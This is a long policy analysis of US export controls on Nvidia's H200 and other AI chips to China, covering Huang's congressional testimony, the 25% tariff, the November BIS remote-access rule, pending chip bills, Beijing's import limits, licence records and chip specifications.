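Huang also described how Washington came to take 25% of H200 sales, a share it now collects as an import tariff. By his account, Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States" and asked for 50% of the proceeds. Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15%, the rate in the 2025 arrangement for the weaker H20. Trump decided on 25%, and Huang accepted. He told the committees that Nvidia would have preferred a lower figure but would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same share of Blackwell sales.

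Huang's account could strengthen the legal argument that the tariff is really a licence fee, because he described haggling with the president over what his company would pay for permission to sell. A court would look first at the tariff proclamation, but anyone challenging it now has sworn testimony about how the number was set.

The political objection is older than the H200 deal. In 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said of the H20 arrangement that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". After Huang's testimony Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale". The complaint is that officials who review a licence are supposed to judge whether the sale is dangerous, but a government that collects a quarter of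 the price has a reason to decide that it isn't.

Two other facts make the worry more serious. Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, which would give Washington a second way to profit from each sale. Huang confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. He said the White House had solicited the money, and that he did not know who had made the request but it was not Trump.

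Some Republicans share the general concern. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened its 3 December hearing by calling it "deeply disturbing" if profit came before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His examples were smuggling and rented computing power abroad, so he was not directly attacking licensed sales. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went further and accused Huang of putting the country's security at risk for years to boost Nvidia's profits.

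Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the payment and the performance limit are separate questions. If an H200 is safe to sell, the tariff moves some of Nvidia's profit to the Treasury, but removing the tariff would not make an unsafe sale any safer. They can also argue that an administration that cared only about money would have allowed Blackwell sales, which Trump has so far refused to do. Huang has said that Nvidia would pay 25% on those sales too, which would be $25 billion a year in a $100 billion market.

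I find this a good answer to the charge that everything is for sale, but it does not settle whether the prospect of revenue helped raise the limit from the H20 to the H200. Cameron's account of the testimony covers the haggling over the price but does not show that anyone traded a faster chip for a larger share. There may be little written record to check. Huang said he usually took Trump's calls alone, routinely deleted messages, and could not recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. Meeks has called for documents and further testimony from Nvidia and senior officials, and Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

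## The case for selling China no advanced chips

Opponents of chip sales to China object to the label "older" because it only compares a chip with the newest American product. They argue that Chinese developers need a certain amount of computing power, and that those who can't get fast chips can make up much of the difference by using more slow ones. They therefore still consider the H200 an advanced chip. They want Washington to stop licensing its sale to China, and to stop Chinese companies from getting American computing power indirectly by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries.

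Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren stated this position in early December. "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips," she said, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). She also wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it ends up in.

Republicans who want tighter rules are often less explicit about the H200. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That statement is compatible with Trump's licensing of H200s, since they are no longer the most advanced chips. The two parties agree most readily about Blackwell and evasion, and the chip bills now before Congress reflect that.

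### Computing power as the bottleneck

A company needs skilled engineers, data, electricity and chips to build a leading AI model. China can supply the first three itself, so opponents of sales see chips as the input that holds its AI companies back. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) similarly describes American policy since October 2022 as a widening effort to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can get for frontier models.

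Opponents of the sales care about the number of chips as much as their generation, so a one-generation lag doesn't reassure them. Suppose that training a model takes a million chip-days. A company with 10,000 chips finishes in 100 days. A company with 2,500 of the same chips needs 400 days, by which time its rival may have trained three more models. If the second company buys another 7,500 chips, it can also finish in 100 days. That cuts its training time by three-quarters, even if the rival has since moved to newer chips. In practice the reduction would be somewhat smaller, because larger groups of chips spend more time exchanging results.

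The best evidence that chips are scarce in China is the trouble Chinese companies take to get them. They have trained models in data centres in Thailand and Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Jensen Huang acknowledged to the Senate on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Companies would have little reason to rent abroad or smuggle if they could get enough computing power at home.

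Supporters of sales can reply that this shows demand for the newest chips, which Chinese companies can't import legally, but not necessarily for the H200. They can also point out that Beijing itself limits imports of American chips, which a country short of computing power would be unlikely to do. But a government trying to build a chip industry may accept a shortage that its AI companies would pay to escape, so the limits don't show how much those companies would buy if they could.

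The harder disagreement is over whether an imported H200 adds to China's total computing power or replaces a Chinese chip. If Chinese factories sell every AI chip they can make, refusing to sell H200s leaves China with less computing power. If Chinese chipmakers have unsold stock or idle capacity, a refusal mostly shifts orders to Huawei. Warren's demand to withhold chipmaking equipment as well partly addresses this, because factories without the right machines can't easily expand to fill the gap.

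### Civilian buyers and military users

The companies that Washington approved to buy H200s are mostly known for shopping, games and video, but opponents worry about where the computing power goes afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officially states this concern in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule it issued on 16 November. BIS says that large amounts of computing power can be used to train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

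Most of these uses don't require the Chinese army to own any chips. A civilian company can train a general model that is good at finding flaws in software, and the state can then use it. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes this more likely, but the company wouldn't have to consent or even know, since an intelligence agency could use a model that anyone can download.

The January 2026 licensing rule, which the administration can cite in its defense, bans military use and requires checks on customers. These conditions do much less to address the misuse of models than the misuse of chips, because a model that a legitimate customer trains for a legitimate purpose can still be useful to an army.

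In November, BIS instead based its rule for renting computing power on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company with no military ties is covered like any other. That is close to the opponents' view that Washington can't reliably sort Chinese buyers into safe and unsafe ones. But BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose which product or video to show next, on the ground that these don't pose the same threat.

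The exemption is sensible if officials can check how the chips are used, but a chip that runs a video recommender during the day could help train a language model at night. A company such as ByteDance has reasons to do both, since it runs a very large recommender system and also develops AI models. The exemption therefore depends on the same kind of customer checks that opponents of H200 sales consider too weak.

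Supporters of sales reply more generally that nearly every useful technology has some military value, and that if the possibility of indirect help were enough to stop a sale, America would have to stop selling China ordinary computers too. Opponents need a threshold that depends at least partly on the size of the military contribution. Their case is strongest for large clusters of chips and weakest for small orders from companies with an obvious commercial use for them.

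### American customers in the queue

The third objection is that selling advanced chips to China leaves fewer for American companies, universities and government laboratories, because factories can make only so many in a year. This would apply even if China posed no military threat. In 2025 Republican senator Jim Banks backed the Gain AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. At the December hearing Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

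The administration wrote a version of the same idea into the January rule, which includes a promise not to delay American orders and caps the volume of chips going to China at 50% of the volume going to American customers. China could still receive one chip for every two that go to American customers, or a third of the combined total.

The promise about delays is also somewhat flexible, because under the Federal Register text the exporter judges delay "taking into account normal lead times". If American customers normally wait six months for a chip, a six-month wait presumably doesn't count as a delay, although they might have waited less if no chips had gone to China.

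The present facts nonetheless support the supply objection least. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, so licensed sales of the chip are not delaying anyone's order now. Over several years, revenue from China could also help pay for new factory capacity. The objection would become stronger if large-scale sales resumed during a shortage, but Washington could then lower the cap without banning the chip.

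### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A ban on sales achieves little if Chinese companies can use the same chips over the internet, as American law allowed for years. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. A Chinese customer could therefore log in to a chip in Malaysia without this counting as an export.

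Chinese companies couldn't get round the rules by buying chips for their foreign subsidiaries, because a licence requirement had covered those subsidiaries since November 2023. BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026, which *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises. Renting chips in someone else's data centre was the larger loophole.

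BIS moved to close it on 16 November with an interim final rule. The rule took effect when it appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November, but BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule after reading them.

Reports have given the rule several names. Its official title refers to "advanced semiconductors", while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence". Under an executive order, the government now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". BIS hasn't created a separate category of superintelligent chips.

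The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has received its chips. A centre that was already serving them has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions".

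Morrison Foerster and Wiley both put the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, the measure of chip speed in the export rules. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the number of H200s that reaches the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre could therefore rent out about 759 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence under this provision. The limit falls to 571 for faster chips rated at 21,000 TPP, the ceiling for case-by-case review of direct sales to China. Companies often install AI chips by the thousand, so BIS has set the limit low enough to cover most serious training projects while leaving room for smaller customers.

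BIS anticipated one way round the threshold, so it adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites whose operators network them to share work as a single system. A company that rented 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators might still stay under the threshold at every site. It would have 7,000 chips but would struggle to train one model on them, because training depends on fast connections between chips. It could more easily use them to run a finished model for customers, which needs much less communication between sites.

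The second provision now requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed with BIS, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The exemption doesn't cover the rental rule, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

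BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences that could include import restrictions and new chip licensing requirements. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

Another part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design and have manufactured abroad. BIS presumes that certain advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips unless shown otherwise, and the new rule gives designers from China and other restricted countries fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Opponents of sales see this as complementing a ban on American chips, because a Chinese designer that could use a leading foreign factory would have less need for Nvidia's chips.

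The rule is much milder than a ban, however, because BIS will review applications for the rental licences case by case, with no presumption of denial. A Malaysian operator could therefore get a licence to rent a thousand H200s to a Chinese company that would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy them for its own data centre in Malaysia. BIS also wrote the control for overseas data centres, so it appears not to cover chips rented inside the United States, though American authorities can inspect those sites more easily.

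However, every large data-centre operator outside the United States now has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese companies from the rest. Some operators may decide that American chips aren't worth the trouble. Supporters of sales can fairly say that this would give business to Chinese suppliers in third countries, the same outcome they fear inside China.

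The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing. The Commerce Department had said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that system and would replace it, but took about a year and a half to do so. In the meantime, AsiaOne reported, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Whatever one thinks of H200 licences, that access seriously weakens the claim that the administration was already keeping the best chips from China.

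### Who in the administration wanted tighter rules

The Commerce Department issued the rule but, unusually, said that others were responsible for it. BIS's press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

The announcement followed a public quarrel over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and is a partner of Nvidia. American officials had been looking into whether restricted chips had reached China through the company. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. On 13 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, AsiaOne reported. The decision was up to the Commerce Department, which had not been in favour of blacklisting it.

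Three days later, Trump described the dispute as a difference of viewpoint, in which one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup". He called both views acceptable and didn't say who held which. Bessent had criticised Commerce for not blacklisting one company, and his department had helped to write a rule on renting chips. That isn't enough to conclude that Bessent wanted confrontation and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted friendly relations.

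Lutnick's own position is less clear. His department didn't blacklist Megaspeed, but its reasons are not public. It is also unclear whether he opposed the remote-access rule. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was completing such a rule, and suggested that it could help the department answer its critics. Commerce may have had a draft that the Treasury and the White House took over, or it may have been preparing to publish their text all along; the press release is consistent with both.

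We can also learn little about older chips from the quarrel. A week after he criticised Commerce, Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" while acknowledging that China could buy the H200. The clearest sign of a split over the H200 is the report that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under Lutnick, pushed approvals through over other agencies' objections, but that doesn't show that Bessent wanted those sales stopped. He seems to have objected mainly to evasion, and he could want smugglers punished while accepting licensed sales.

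By then, the politics had shifted. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang and Nvidia had been "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the revelations before his resignation had called that argument into question. The woman at the centre of those revelations had worked at Megaspeed. Koren may well be right about the political effect, but the scandal is not evidence about whether H200 sales help or harm the United States. She also said the new rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company, so Bessent's side arguably got more than it had asked for.

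Reuters reported that senior White House officials had discussed pushing Lutnick out, but Trump said on 16 November that he had no plans to replace him.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

Members of Congress who distrust the administration's judgement on chips want limits in statute, because officials can rewrite rules that other officials wrote. They have attached three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so attaching measures to it is a good way to pass those that might never get a vote of their own.

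The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks leads, is the one that bears most directly on sales. By Faisal's account, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, it would:

- bar American companies from selling chips of Blackwell's calibre to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months;
- give Congress 30 days to block licences for sales of other advanced chips;
- restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, in language that Republican senator Dave McCormick supports.

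The ban would change who can relax the policy. It would not stop H200 sales, and BIS doesn't currently license Blackwell for China. Without the Act, the administration could raise the ceilings in its own rule and start approving Blackwell exports, as Trump has suggested he might in a few years. Under the Act, he would have to wait for the ban to expire or persuade Congress to change the law.

For the H200, the 30-day window matters more. It would give opponents a chance to stop particular sales, but how hard that would be depends on the procedure. Congress has a similar review period for foreign arms sales, and it can block a sale only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. If chip licences worked the same way, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. They might still find the window useful, because Congress would learn of licences that officials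 now grant privately.

To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters track where their advanced AI chips are, or monitor stocks of them, after the chips leave the United States. Nvidia announced a partial step of its own on 30 November, saying it would require foreign "neocloud" customers, whose main business is renting out AI chips, to adopt software that can track processors for American government audits.

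The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines, and much of its cost would fall on foreign companies. It would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing provision from an outright ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has much to lose if Washington grants that permission sparingly.

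Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing objected within days to the plan to include all three measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (see Cooper and Burke's 2026 comparison of the two, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

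Some conservatives wanted the chip measures taken out of the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that the bill should not include provisions that would harm the American AI chip industry. In the short run, though, a Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia little expected revenue, because the company has told investors to expect none from China. The larger cost would be losing the chance to sell there later, which Huang values at far more than the H200 has earned.

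Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report that he had not signalled support for the bills before. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, and on 4 December Faisal reported that Congress could release the combined text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and Trump sign it before any of the three measures became law.

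## Why China limits imports of American chips, and why H200 shipments stopped

While Congress debated how far to restrict chip sales to China, the Chinese government was already keeping most H200s out. Beijing condemns American export controls, as it did on 17 November, but it also restricts imports of chips that Washington has licensed. A government can consistently do both if it wants to decide for itself which chips its companies may buy.

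Beijing has said very little about its import limits, and most reporting on them relies on unnamed sources. Reuters put questions to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, in early November, but neither replied. Outsiders have to infer the government's reasons from what officials told companies and the imports they allowed.

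### The case for keeping American chips out

A Chinese company that relies on American chips can lose its supply almost overnight, as happened with the H20 in April 2025. H200 buyers face the same risk, since BIS can refuse the next application and Congress may soon get a chance to block licences. A data centre full of H200s would keep working after a cut-off, but its owner couldn't add matching chips, and its engineers would have to move their work quickly to another maker's software.

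AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a republished Reuters report, attributes the limits to concern about this dependence. Beijing's concern and Jensen Huang's main argument for selling to China both assume that companies find it hard to leave Nvidia's chips and software once they have built on them.

One objection to the limits is that they cause the very shortage Beijing fears. Even if Washington cut off supplies in 2028, Chinese companies could use American chips until then and keep the ones they had bought. The best argument for the limits is that switching to Chinese chips takes years, and companies will put it off for as long as they can buy from Nvidia. On this view, accepting a smaller shortage now prevents a larger one later, at a time Washington chooses.

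Import limits also reserve customers for Chinese chipmakers. In late January, a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis described Beijing as trying to balance surging demand for AI chips against the growth of its own semiconductor industry. A new chipmaker needs customers in order to improve, but its early products are usually worse than the market leader's, so customers with a free choice don't buy them. Restricting imports gives Chinese chipmakers those customers, but it leaves China's AI companies with less computing power or worse chips. The policy works only if Chinese factories can fill the orders that Nvidia loses.

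Beijing has also raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways for an outsider to track or control the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. American proposals to make exporters track their chips give Chinese officials some reason to worry, even if no existing chip has such a feature. But security explains the H200 limits less well than worry about depending on American chips does. Officials who thought the H200 was compromised would be unlikely to let the country's largest internet companies install thousands of them.

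Beijing may also be using the limits to strengthen its bargaining position, as HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* suggested in January. Washington collects a 25% tariff on each licensed chip and Nvidia wants the Chinese market back, so Beijing can offer to allow imports. That would be a reason to keep the restrictions informal, because officials can relax an unpublished instruction without repealing anything.

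### From a near-ban to a quota

The restrictions began within weeks of Trump's announcement that China could buy the H200. By 8 January, China had reportedly told technology firms to pause their H200 orders (Nusca, 2026). On 13 January, officials summoned Chinese technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. HotHardware gave university research partnerships as an example of what might qualify.

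That same week, customs authorities told customs agents that H200s were not permitted to enter China. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. The authorities gave no reason and did not say how long the ban would last, according to Zakomoldina's summary of the Reuters reporting. It was also unclear whether the ban applied to existing orders.

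The American licensing rule took effect on 15 January, two days after the meetings, so Beijing was restricting the H200 before Washington formally made it easier to export.

Chinese companies still wanted the H200 and had ordered more than two million by late January, according to the Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. The report called Beijing's hesitation the main barrier to shipments.

By July, Beijing had apparently moved from a near-ban to a quota. The Information reported that month that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

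Dividing the work this way makes sense if Beijing wants to limit dependence without holding back its best AI developers. AsiaOne described the H200 as especially useful for training when used with Nvidia's software. A finished model is easier to move to other hardware, because engineers can adapt it once and then run it for millions of users. Inference also gives Chinese chipmakers steady demand that grows as more people use AI. However, officials would have trouble enforcing the division, because a company can also use an H200 imported for training to answer users' questions.

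By early November, Beijing had let some chips in but had not approved large-scale imports. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. One person said that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan (over $100,000) per chip, including the rest of the server. Sellers were offering servers with Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan.

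Large companies also turned to a weaker Nvidia product. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 each. If Nvidia fills the orders, Beijing's limits on the H200 will have pushed companies partly towards Chinese chips and partly towards less powerful Nvidia ones.

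### From 3.4 million requests to a few deliveries

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips, which the government normally keeps confidential. The committee called it the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and show both what companies asked for and what Washington approved. Nvidia's sales figures and Reuters' reporting are the main evidence for what happened after those decisions.

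| Stage | Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,444,160 | Nvidia and AMD chips | Official records |
| Approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD chips | Official records |
| Nvidia's share of approvals | 579,868 | H200s | Calculated from the records |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 | H200s | Two unnamed people, via AsiaOne |
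| Obtained by several large internet companies | about 10,000 each | H200s | One unnamed person, via AsiaOne |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's licensed Hopper products | Nvidia's results |

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for, and a smaller share for some buyers. Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) puts the approval for Tencent at 75,000.

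In that breakdown, BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips each for the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary. The repeated figure suggests that officials set a standard maximum rather than assessing each buyer's needs. ByteDance and Tencent could each get 150,000 chips by using both suppliers, so the maximum was fairly loose. If the four AMD approvals listed here were the only ones, AMD's total was 300,000 chips, which leaves 579,868 for Nvidia.

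Committee members were more concerned about the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, a former American official, as saying that companies on the list received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. The four companies were approved to buy 272,000 chips, 31% of the total, but this figure counts chips licensed rather than chips delivered. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

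Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, also said that Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he called "fake companies" and suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and connections to firms under national security sanctions. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales to them, but he did not say that it had. The committee added that every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Because the ratings were all the same, they were not much help in deciding which applications to examine.

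The administration can reasonably defend the volume it approved, since officials turned down or left undecided three-quarters of what the companies asked for. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". BIS said several agencies take part in each decision. But a low approval rate is only partly reassuring, because exporters that expect cuts have a reason to ask for more than they need.

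The records, dated 11 May, mark these licences "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the House committee that "very few" H200s and similar chips had been shipped under licence. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that his answer covered both mainland China and Hong Kong.

This makes the Hong Kong stockpile puzzling. If Kessler was right, nearly all of the 600,000 chips arrived in the sixteen weeks between his testimony and Reuters' report. The stockpile is also slightly larger than Nvidia's total approvals up to May, even without counting any H200s that had gone on to the mainland. The excess is not very important, because BIS may have approved more chips after May or Reuters' sources may have rounded up.

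The gap between the stockpile and Nvidia's sales is much larger. Fintool's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Imports Days After US Approval* (2026), an article by an automated agent, valued the two million H200s on order in January at roughly $54 billion. That gives an approximate price per chip:

$54 billion ÷ 2,000,000 = $27,000

At this price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. The price is a rough estimate, but it would have to be as low as $4,000 per chip for Nvidia's sales in that quarter to account for the whole stockpile.

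One possible explanation is that Nvidia or a distributor still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so unsold stock in a warehouse would not be in the $2.4 billion. But someone would have paid the 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States. On 600,000 chips at $27,000 each, the tariff would be about $4 billion, a large sum to pay on goods that Beijing might not let in. The other possibilities are that many of the chips reached Hong Kong by another route, or that there are far fewer of them than Reuters' two sources believed.

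The deliveries fit the revenue better. If five companies each obtained 10,000 chips, they would have spent about $1.35 billion. Smaller buyers, other Hopper products and chips that customers had bought but not yet brought to the mainland could account for the rest. Based on these figures, Nvidia probably sold tens of thousands of H200s to China in that quarter, while official records show that Washington was willing to allow far more.

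### Nvidia's announcement of 17 November

Colette Kress told investors on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and that its sales forecast included none. Reuters reported that she didn't explain why the shipments had stopped or whether they might resume. Two days later, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company had stopped "despite receiving some licenses". That suggests a lack of American permission was not the main obstacle, but it doesn't show what was.

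Kress's statement that shipments had stopped was more important than the sales forecast. Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its previous quarterly results, and it then sold $2.4 billion of them. She did not say when shipments stopped, which could have been at any time between late October and the day she spoke.

### Why the shipments stopped

Beijing's import limits best explain why Nvidia sold so few H200s in 2026. Washington had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands by May, yet almost none had shipped by mid-July. That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities, and Nvidia's licensed sales reached $2.4 billion in the following quarter. Shipments rose after Beijing relaxed its position, although Nvidia may also have needed those months to make and test the chips. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst,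 also told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised imports.

The limits don't explain as well why shipments stopped altogether in the autumn, since Nvidia had been selling under them for months. If the stockpile in Hong Kong already held hundreds of thousands of H200s, Nvidia may have stopped because it had no reason to send more. Beijing may also have stopped giving permission, although sales of about 89,000 chips would have been well below the reported ceiling of 200,000.

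Bessent's remark on 20 November about a "paucity of orders" from China offers another explanation. If he meant that Chinese companies did not want the H200, the evidence suggests otherwise. They ordered more than two million in January, and the price of H200 servers on the unofficial market had tripled by October, which would be unlikely if few people wanted them. Interest may have fallen since January, and the orders for RTX Pro cards suggest that some companies had given up waiting, but the import limits would have caused that decline.

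Bessent's full remark fits the other evidence better than the phrase alone suggests. He said that orders were scarce as the Chinese tried to build their own chips, which could describe the government's policy as well as the companies' preferences. Companies can't place many firm orders for chips they aren't allowed to import. Bessent also had a reason to play down demand. In the same round of comments, he said that Nvidia's exports needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). He was speaking one day after the House committee published the licence records, and weak Chinese demand would make those licences look less dangerous.

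Political pressure on Nvidia could explain the timing of the halt. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The administration issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, and Kress announced the halt the next day. Stopping would have cost Nvidia little, since the licensed sales were worth roughly 2% of the $108 billion or so in revenue it had forecast for the quarter. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error".

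Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to giving a political reason. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted him as saying the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He could as easily have meant Beijing as Washington, since both restrict the chips on security grounds. Some of the pressure on Nvidia came too late to have caused the halt. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman announced Huang's testimony on 18 November. The House committee released its records on 19 November, the same day EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general had subpoenaed Nvidia over whether its chips had reached China. If shipments had already stopped by early November, Huang's resignation could not have caused the halt either.

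The most likely explanation is that Beijing's limits had left Nvidia with little H200 business in China, and the scandal gave the company a reason to end what remained, or at least to say it had. Nvidia could test the political part of this explanation by resuming shipments now that Huang is back. Beijing could change the numbers more directly by letting in chips from the Hong Kong stockpile. If the stockpile is anywhere near as large as Reuters' sources said, Beijing could admit several times as many H200s as Nvidia sold in its latest quarter without any new shipments from Nvidia.

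## How much computing power older chips would give China

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip, but on paper it beats anything sold today by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Supporters of sales can point to the H200's age, and opponents to its lead over Huawei's chips. Its effect in China depends more on how many H200s Chinese companies receive, and whether they use them to train models or to run them, than on the chip's age.

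### The chips compared

The table includes two of Huawei's Ascend chips because the newer one is slower than its predecessor but has faster memory. TPP is the measure of speed in the American export rules.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 2025 |
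| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 | 22 | second half of 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 | by 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | late 2026 |

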